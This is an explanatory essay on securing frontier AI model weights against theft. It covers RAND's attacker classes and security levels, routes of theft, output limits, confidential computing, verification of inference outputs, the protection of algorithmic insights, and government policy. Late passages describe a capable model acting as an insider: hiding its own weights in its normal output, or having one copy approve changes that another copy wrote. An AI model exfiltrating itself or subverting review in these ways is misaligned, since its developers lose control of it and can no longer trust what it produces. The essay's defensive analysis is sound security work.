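RAND defines each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level should stop the class with the same number and all weaker classes.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | An amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| **OC2** | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
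| **OC3** | A crime syndicate, a well-funded terrorist group or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| **OC4** | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| **OC5** | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets understate what a state can do. A state that has spent years collecting software flaws and secret access can reuse them at little extra cost, so it can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer can. An insider may have almost no money but already has a badge and a password. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

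RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the matching attackers. It is less confident about SL5, the highest level, and says only that someone could plausibly claim it would stop most OC5 operations.

### Thirty-eight routes

RAND lists 38 routes for stealing model weights, grouped into nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

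| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised code** | 4 | Uses software flaws to take control of a machine |
| **Stolen credentials** | 4 | Gets hold of a real user's login, or extends what it allows |
| **Attacks on access control** | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who may log in |
| **Ways round the main defences** | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, or a copy or entrance with weaker protection |
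| **AI-specific routes** | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software or the model's own answers, including through distillation and model extraction |
| **Unusual access to data or networks** | 3 | Eavesdrops, reads signals that hardware gives off, or reaches a network with no outside connection |
| **Physical access** | 7 | Gets to the equipment in person, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
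| **Supply chain** | 3 | Gets in through a supplier's software, equipment or staff |
| **Human intelligence** | 5 | Bribes, threatens or plants an employee, or puts pressure on the company |

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance that one operation succeeds, and a 5 means more than 80%. They assumed the target was an average technology company protected at SL1, and counted an operation as a success if it got the attacker closer to the weights, even without reaching them.

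Tricking employees scored 3 even for amateurs, and 5 for OC3 and above. Bribery scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired scored 1 below OC4, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. RAND counts eight routes that only states are likely to manage, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

Low scores are less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

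Strong defences in one category also do little to strengthen the others. In an invented example, an attacker has three independent routes to the weights, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 66%. Closing one route completely still leaves a 51% chance, and a determined attacker would probably shift effort to the remaining two.

### What the experts agreed on

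The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do. They also agreed that insiders are a major source of risk and that the AI-specific routes to theft are uncertain.

They disagreed most about states, particularly over two routes. One is the side channel, a physical clue such as the time a computation takes or the radio signals a machine gives off. The other is access to bulk supplies of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. An attacker who has to find each zero-day may spend months on it, while an attacker with a large stock can try another whenever one fails.

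Secrecy explains part of the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state operations, so known cases are a poor guide.

### Ordinary good practice: SL1 and SL2

A company reaches SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products properly. It encrypts the weights as best it can, limits access to relevant groups of staff, logs who uses the weights, requires a second proof of identity at login and updates its software within a few weeks. RAND advises companies at this level not to invent their own security systems, because doing so is more likely to add flaws than remove them.

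SL2 applies these basics everywhere, because a single gap can let an attacker in. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff log in with a physical security key, which is much harder than a password to steal through a fake website. Outside specialists also test the defences.

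Encryption at rest scrambles the stored file so that nobody can read it without a key. At SL2 the company holds the keys in a separate system, so a thief who copies the file still needs the key. However, the machine must unscramble the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them.

The company also has to track every copy of the weights. Researchers often copy a model to another server for an experiment, and that server may have weaker protection than the original. The experts gave attackers in OC1 and OC2 a score of 2 for finding and using such a copy, and gave states a 5. SL2 allows several copies as long as they all meet the same rules, but it is not meant to stop insiders.

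### Protection from insiders: SL3

At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff work through a narrow interface that lets them use the weights without reading them. For example, a customer-facing system might accept only text and return only text. A researcher who needs more freedom could run any code, but on a machine that releases very little data. Another researcher might work directly with the weights in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or remove storage devices.

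An interface that looks harmless can still leak weights. If a function returns any single weight the caller chooses, someone could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. RAND therefore wants the security team to review each interface for ways to abuse it. It warns that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives full access to the weights, so SL3 would change how some researchers do their jobs.

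RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run code on the output-limited machines, at most 50 have direct access in isolated rooms, and at most 20 copy the weights. Some experts thought the weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces ease this conflict because they let more people use a model without being able to take it.

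At least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights. A lone insider then needs an accomplice, unless an emergency override or a forgotten access route bypasses the check. An outside hacker might get round the rule by taking over two employees' computers and using one to approve a change made on the other. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other staff have time to notice the change.

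The insider programme includes background checks, with extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and an easy way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases colleagues had noticed something wrong before the arrest. Staff who expect monitoring may be less tempted to steal.

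SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four, and SL5 eight. If each layer had a 20% chance of failing against a particular attacker, two would fail together 4% of the time and four only 0.16% of the time. These figures are correct only if the failures are unrelated. If the same administrator can switch off all four layers, an attacker who bribes that person may defeat them all.

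### Checking suppliers

A developer depends on software and equipment that other companies make. At SL3, the developer keeps a list of all its software and requires suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the developer itself. SL4 allows only approved programs to run on important machines and requires evidence of how suppliers built them. At SL5, software must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source, such as one that national security agencies recommend.

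Evidence of where a program came from does not prove that it is safe. One of RAND's examples is a backdoor in xz, a free compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool, then added the backdoor in 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. Because the attacker had become one of the tool's maintainers, a check that the software came from its usual maintainers would not have caught the backdoor.

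RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because each package relies on so many others. Removing unneeded packages may therefore help more than inspecting them all.

### Isolation: SL4 and SL5

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. At this level, the developer assumes that such attackers know of many unreported flaws, so it cannot rely on software alone. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines and removes parts such as cameras, wireless cards and unused ports. All traffic passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. Guards and electronic systems control the entrances so that even two people together cannot get in without further approval.

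RAND also expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4, including at least ten with direct experience of state hackers. The team must be able to block changes that would weaken security, even if those changes would help sell the product.

SL5 offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network that data can leave only after several people have reviewed and approved it. This might suit training and some research, but a model on such a network cannot answer customers' requests over the internet.

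The other is a new device modelled on the tamper-resistant boxes that banks and internet companies use to protect important encryption keys. The device would hold the weights and run the model inside a sealed case, and no command could make it release the weights. RAND knew of no such device for frontier models in 2024, and its designers would have to solve several problems. For example, a large model runs on many chips that must exchange data quickly, so the protection has to cover the connections between them.

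RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart (2025, *Security*), speaking for an industry task force on SL5, asked whether a developer could still run models for customers at that level. She thinks doing so will require much simpler systems, because every extra component gives an attacker something else to try.

The experts disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, and because nobody can easily test RAND's lists against a billion-dollar attack, they are best read as informed guesses about what might work.

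### Protecting weights while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use, which encryption at rest does not do. A chip sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside this area. The chip can send a signed statement, called an attestation, that shows what code is running there. The system that holds the decryption key releases it only if that code is on an approved list.

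RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but did not think it was ready for general use in 2024. RAND also set strict conditions. The approved code must release only the model's answers, the key that decrypts the weights must never leave the protected area, and the chip must withstand physical attacks. The AI chips available at the time did not meet the last condition.

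In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations, and could then make an unprotected machine look protected, including one with Nvidia's AI chips.

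The attack requires physical access to the server, and the chipmakers say their designs are not meant to stop such attacks. Confidential computing can therefore still make theft much harder for a hacker in another country, but it is weaker against a technician in a rented data centre or a customer who has the model on its own premises. A developer that relies on it still has to control who has physical access to the machines.

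### How fast the weights can leave

Frontier models are large, which helps defenders because the weights take a long time to copy over a slow connection. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second but 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform fairly well when each parameter takes only four bits, which would halve the terabyte. Part of a model might also be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the valuable part is at most a tenth of the file's size. The table shows how long a thief would need in each case, including at two limits that RAND suggests.

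| Limit on output | 1 TB (full file) | 500 GB (four-bit copy) | 100 GB (RAND's cautious assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 gigabit per second** | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| **1 megabit per second** | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| **5% of the full file per year (SL4)** | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| **400 kilobytes per hour (an SL3 example)** | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

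At SL4, hardware has to enforce the limit on how fast data can leave, for example through a cable that cannot carry data any faster. Even an attacker who controls every computer inside cannot raise that limit. At lower levels, software may enforce the limit, and the same attacker might be able to switch it off.

Small allowances can also add up, so a company has to limit the total as well as each person's share. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year. But it also suggests letting up to 50 researchers each take out 1 gigabyte a month, and together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the whole model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months.

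Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. Its systems restrict the flow of data out of the places that hold the weights and can block unusual traffic. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

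RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and badly disrupt legitimate work. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on how the developer uses the model. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token, which is enough data to carry a 1-terabyte model four times over. RAND's SL4 limit would allow only about 34 million tokens a day, so the service would have to cut its output by a factor of almost 30,000.

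Outgoing data is much easier to limit when a model is used only internally, because its answers can stay on the company's own network. Public deployment creates a large stream of outgoing data in which a thief can hide stolen weights, and it also gives rivals something to study. When that stream is too large to restrict, the developer has to check what is in it.

### Checking the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls the servers that answer customers. The attacker slightly changes the answers to hide pieces of the weights in their wording. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and reassembles the weights. Each answer may look normal, so a filter that searches for strange text could miss the theft.

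The proposed defence relies on how servers choose tokens. The server uses a random number to pick each token from the model's probabilities. That number is generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random number is 0.75. The server should pick the second word, because the number falls between 0.7 and 0.9. If the answer contains the first word instead, a separate, trusted server can detect the mismatch by repeating the calculation.

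In practice, honest servers do not always agree, because computers round numbers and chips may add them in a different order each time. If the random number is extremely close to 0.7, a tiny rounding difference could change which word is picked. An attacker can still hide information in these cases. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token and flag the unlikely ones, which limits how much an attacker can hide without raising an alarm.

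Researchers tested the method on open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry stolen data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. For the service that sends 4 terabytes a day, the same percentage would allow 20 gigabytes a day, so stealing the model would take about 50 days, and stealing only 100 gigabytes would take five. Large services therefore need a tighter check, or some other way to limit the traffic.

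The trusted server needs to check only a sample of the answers. If it checks a random 1% and the attacker alters 1,000 answers in ways the test can detect, it has about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. It also works faster than the original server because it can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token. Mathematical proofs that a server ran the model correctly would give stronger assurance, but Rinberg and colleagues report that these can take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token. At 500 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost three days to prove.

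False alarms could be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to whole answers, ten million checks would produce up to 100,000 false alarms at 1% and 1,000 at 0.01%. A security team could probably investigate 1,000, but might start to ignore 100,000. An attacker may also spread a theft across so many answers that no single one looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with "anytime-valid" statistical tests, which let a defender check evidence as it accumulates without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

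The method also requires that the attacker has no side channel, does not control the trusted server or its records, and does not know which answers the server will check. The trusted server must hold a copy of the model, which the developer must protect too. These conditions are hard to meet against a state, but they concern a small system that the developer can isolate and protect more easily than every machine that serves the public.

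### Why methods are harder to hold

Output limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. At RAND's SL4 limit for a 1-terabyte model, sending out the weights would take 20 years, but sending out a 10-kilobyte file describing a new training method would take about six seconds. An employee could also memorize the main idea and take it with them.

RAND's 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal insights. With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept most of the routes from the study of weight theft and added six. Several of the new routes require little technical skill, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation or learning from a former employee. Even amateurs could use some routes, mainly because those routes rely on mistakes by the company and its staff.

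The report sets out five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A company starts with a suitable level of protection for its weights, then adds measures to protect the insights.

| Level | How the company divides up knowledge | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| **ISL1** | No special divisions | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| **ISL2** | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training and proper procedures for staff who leave |
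| **ISL3** | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Labels on documents, and no personal devices for AI research |
| **ISL4** | Encryption separates the compartments, so even a system administrator cannot cross them | Shielded rooms, travel rules and limits on remote work |
| **ISL5** | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Government-style vetting, no remote work and living quarters on site |

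Strict compartments hinder AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different parts of a project. Thiergart thinks that the extreme version used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed about the need for strong protection and its drawbacks, but disagreed about when the benefits outweighed them.

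They also disagreed about physical protection. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were worth the money. This may reflect what each group has seen at work, since a company's security team rarely learns that a foreign agency has listened to its conversations.

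Insights can also cross between compartments through AI tools. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show one team's method to another team not supposed to see it. At ISL4, the report therefore rules out assistants that run on outside systems. A company would also have to give its internal assistants the same limits as the employees who use them.

### When AI finds the flaws

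RAND's experts scored attackers in 2024, before AI systems could reliably find serious software flaws. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Less than a year later, in April 2026, AISI saw large jumps in AI systems' cyber skills.

These systems make RAND's classes of attacker less stable, because the classes depend on how many skilled people an attacker has and how long they can work, and AI can replace some of that labour. An amateur with a capable open model, such as GLM-5.2, which AISI tested, could get further than RAND's description of OC1 suggests, but may still lack the judgement to attack a well-defended company.

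The bigger change may be that AI makes it easier to find zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about. RAND's experts disagreed about how readily attackers could obtain them in bulk, and SL3's two independent layers are meant to withstand only their occasional use. If AI lets OC3 attackers such as crime syndicates find many zero-days, developers may need some SL4 measures to stop them.

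AISI's results do not show that this has happened, because nobody was defending its simulated networks. Finding a way into the office network is also only one part of stealing the weights, and the results provide little evidence about bribery, physical break-ins or limits built into hardware.

Defenders can use the same systems, and a frontier developer can use its newest model before anyone else. RAND wants an SL4 security team to be able to find zero-days itself, which used to require rare and expensive specialists. A model could now search for them in the developer's own code and in the outside software it relies on. The developer's head start lasts only until an open model catches up, and it may be shorter against a state that has a strong model of its own.

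Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone fixes it in time. At SL3, RAND allows two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven on the systems that run the company's services. Those deadlines may be too long if AI lets attackers exploit a flaw within hours of a fix being released. Updating faster reduces this risk, but installing updates before testing them properly can break a service or let in a supplier's update that has been tampered with.

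As models get better at helping attackers break into software, security measures that do not depend on flawless software become more valuable. An attacker who uses a better model to take over a server still cannot send data faster than its cable allows, or transmit wirelessly from a machine whose radio has been removed. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, with fewer connections to them, also leaves attackers less code to search for flaws.

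A model may be a threat to its own weights. Thiergart argues that developers should treat capable AI systems as a new kind of insider, because they work inside the company and might act against its wishes. Background checks and fear of prosecution barely apply to software. Requiring two people to approve a change also protects much less if one copy of a model writes it, another copy reviews it and the staff simply accept the result.

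Checking answers would not stop a model that had learned to hide its own weights in its normal output. The trusted server would run the same model, get the same words and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues say their method cannot detect this. A hardware limit on output would still slow such a leak, but a developer could set a strict limit only for a model with few outside users.

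## How well developers protect their weights, and who should require more

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. RAND designed that level to stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees, but not a leading state's hackers. If the rating is right, a state might need only a routine operation, rather than one of its rare top-priority ones, to steal the weights of some of the world's most capable models.

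### How good the evidence is

The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, has studied both companies' security practices. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

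Both companies gave general replies. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic agreed that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company is reported to have claimed a higher level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic objected to the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Gupta and ProtoThema do not mention this objection. If it is accurate, the rating could be too low or too high, because RAND may not have known about a strong control that the company keeps quiet about, or about a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

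Anthropic's own account of its weight security supports the rating, at least for Anthropic. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company says it aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown flaws, and it says no frontier developer currently can. The security blog rud.is summarises this part of the report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

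Anthropic's target leaves out sophisticated insiders, whom it defined in May 2025 as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. A company has to stop such insiders to reach RAND's SL3, so Anthropic's target is lower on this point, which fits a rating of "just below".

Anthropic goes further on other points. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights and a rule that only approved programs may run, which RAND asks for only at SL4. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have gaps.

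Intruders can reach a developer's models through its suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outsider tipped off the company, which then cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the models but took no weights. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic had not noticed the problem itself, and it might not get a tip about a foreign spy.

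### What developers have promised

Developers have made promises about weight security since at least July 2023, when leading American companies told the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights. Their later policies are more detailed but hard to compare.

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, numbered separately from RAND's levels. It adopted the third, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, and described the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In February 2026 it rewrote the policy behind these levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

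The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. But Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists controls such as restricted access, supply-chain checks and outside audits for models with dangerous capabilities. It does not tie these controls to a RAND security level, so a reader cannot tell from the list whether OpenAI means to stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence service.

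Anthropic describes the limits of its security most clearly, and Google DeepMind sets the clearest targets. None of the three developers promises to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

### Whether anyone could stop a state

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The Financial Times rating suggests that two of the leading companies have risen by less than one level since then. They may still have improved a good deal, since RAND's levels are wide and Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of the talk.

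Ladish thought reaching SL5 might take five years and about a third of an AI company's budget. He took the five-year estimate from RAND's early work on the research still needed, and said he did not know whether it was right. The budget share was his own guess. He also called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because engineers already know how to secure most of the parts.

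Other people worry more about lost time than money. Under strict security, researchers have to wait for approval to run experiments or install tools, and may not be able to take detailed results out of a secure network. Safety research could suffer most, because much of it involves testing the newest model in many different ways or examining its inner workings. A new program written inside the company to replace outside software also has few users to find its flaws, whereas a popular program has had thousands.

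Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts most of these drawbacks in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* but thinks they apply to a goal that is too broad. He would largely give up on protecting algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the most capable models, which few people need to access directly. He compares these weights to the private keys that make secure websites possible. A thief could do billions of dollars of damage with the most important keys, but their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

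The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. The owner of such a key can keep it in one sealed device and use it rarely, while a company that sells access to a popular model has to load the weights onto thousands of chips and send out answers all day. Thiergart's SL5 task force is still working out whether a developer can run a model this way at the highest level of security.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people and machines need direct access to the weights. If Brundage is right that researchers can do nearly all their work through narrow interfaces, a developer can protect the weights without slowing other work. But if safety researchers often need the weights themselves, restricting access could severely delay their research. A company could measure the delay by moving several research teams to restricted access for a few months and comparing their output with that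 of similar teams that keep direct access.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve both security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). This is a first real figure for how long such improvements can delay development. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software with its own.

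According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead. Security alone sets Anthropic back by less than this, because some of the time goes to alignment, and smaller research projects have continued. But Anthropic has not said that the work will bring it to SL4, so six weeks is not an estimate of the delay needed to stop a state from stealing its weights.

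Existing data centres may be another obstacle. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, the consultancy behind *America's Superintelligence Project*. Gladstone warned that companies might be unable to refit dozens of data centres for the security they will need. A developer that delays may therefore have to build replacements. Gladstone had also heard of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, but did not say whether this included weights.

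Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder. Its computing is spreading across more providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. It also points out that tighter checks on customers and better protection against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Why a company does too little by itself

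A developer pays the whole cost of its security but would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stricter security would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 40% to 20% and cost the company $3 billion in delayed sales. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The company can expect to save 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion, so the security is a bad investment for its shareholders, even though the company and everyone else together can expect to save $10 billion.

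The company's share of the harm may be smaller still if nobody finds out. Brundage notes that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company loses no customers and suffers no damage to its reputation. A thief who uses a stolen model quietly also does not stop the owner from selling it.

Competition makes this worse. Brundage says companies under competitive pressure tighten security gradually and do what they think they can afford. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what companies say about the danger and what they spend on security.

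One careful company also achieves little if similar models are easier to steal. If four developers have equally capable models and each faces an independent 40% chance of theft, there is an 87% chance that a thief gets at least one. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, that chance falls only to 81%, but if all four do, it falls to 34%. This may be why Google DeepMind makes its measures depend on those of other developers, but a company can also use that reasoning as an excuse to wait.

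In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a force in the other direction, a "race to the top" in which good recruits choose a company for its responsible practices and its competitors copy those practices. This works best for practices that recruits can see and like. Recruits cannot easily judge how well a company guards its weights, and they may dislike the strictest measures once they have to work under them.

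### Rules, agreements and outside help

A company gets only part of the benefit of securing its weights. Governments can correct for this by requiring better security or helping to pay for it. The table lists the main measures so far.

| Measure | Which attackers it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers' own policies** | Anthropic leaves out states with novel attacks and sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels. OpenAI sets no level. | Mostly the companies |
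| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | Insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects | The European Commission |
| **US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded** | None. It restricted lawful transfers abroad. | The Commerce Department would have, through licences |
| **California's SB 53** | "Internal or external parties", however capable | The attorney general can sue, but nobody makes routine inspections |
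| **White House accord of September 2026** | None in the terms reported | An outside auditor, with no legal force |
| **Help from intelligence agencies** | Foreign states | Nobody, unless the agencies also test the defences |

The European Union comes closest to a general requirement. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to comply. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

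Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. By requesting information, the Commission can learn that a company has no plan for dealing with insiders, but not whether an existing plan would work, because a company can only send what it knows about its own defences. The code also lets each developer decide whether it expects states to attack. After the Financial Times report, the Commission could reasonably ask any signatory that left states out to explain why.

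American federal policy has moved away from binding rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule might have stopped a company from moving its weights to a poorly protected foreign data centre, but a licence requirement does not stop thieves.

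California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own published rules. A company that promises little therefore has few rules it can be fined for breaking. Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires.

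Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could do a lot of good if it tested the security of the weights, but a company could legally ignore the results.

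Amodei now wants Congress to require outside testing of frontier models. Under his proposal, summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and try to break through the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. Hot Air suspects a scheme to benefit Anthropic, because many organisations that might do the testing have ties to its founders and funders. Those ties are a good reason for the government to choose and pay the testers, but they do little to weaken the case for testing, since Anthropic would have to pass too.

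Congress should also look closely at which state laws a federal law would replace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Amodei's new essay opposes such broad preemption, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Help from intelligence agencies is the only measure in the table that deals mainly with states. Rosen wants the agencies to give developers classified threat assessments and expertise, which no company can buy. But the NSA also uses software flaws to break into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer not to disclose a flaw that a developer needs to fix. Companies can also ignore its advice without penalty, and Neuberger thinks the government should require developers to do more.

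Brundage also suggests that governments share the cost by funding confidential computing and well-documented interfaces that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to take it. Every developer could then use the results, which would reduce the disadvantage of being the first to tighten security.

A sensible American law would combine these measures. It would base the class of attacker a company must defend against on what its model can do, so a company whose model could carry out serious cyberattacks would have to prepare for more than criminals. The government would pay for some of the research and share what it knows about the attackers. The law would also need to require independent testers to try to steal the weights, because the other measures would achieve little without such tests.

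### Trying to steal the weights

A useful test would use a decoy file, worthless but as large as a real model, which the developer would store and handle exactly like the real weights. Testers would try to get it out of the building or the network before the security team stopped them. Only a few senior people at the company would know when the test was happening.

To test for SL3, each team would get the resources of an OC3 attacker, including up to $1 million. Some teams would start outside the company, and others would get an ordinary researcher's account and badge, because Anthropic's stated aims are weakest on insiders. To test for SL4, each team would get the resources of an OC4 attacker, including up to $10 million.

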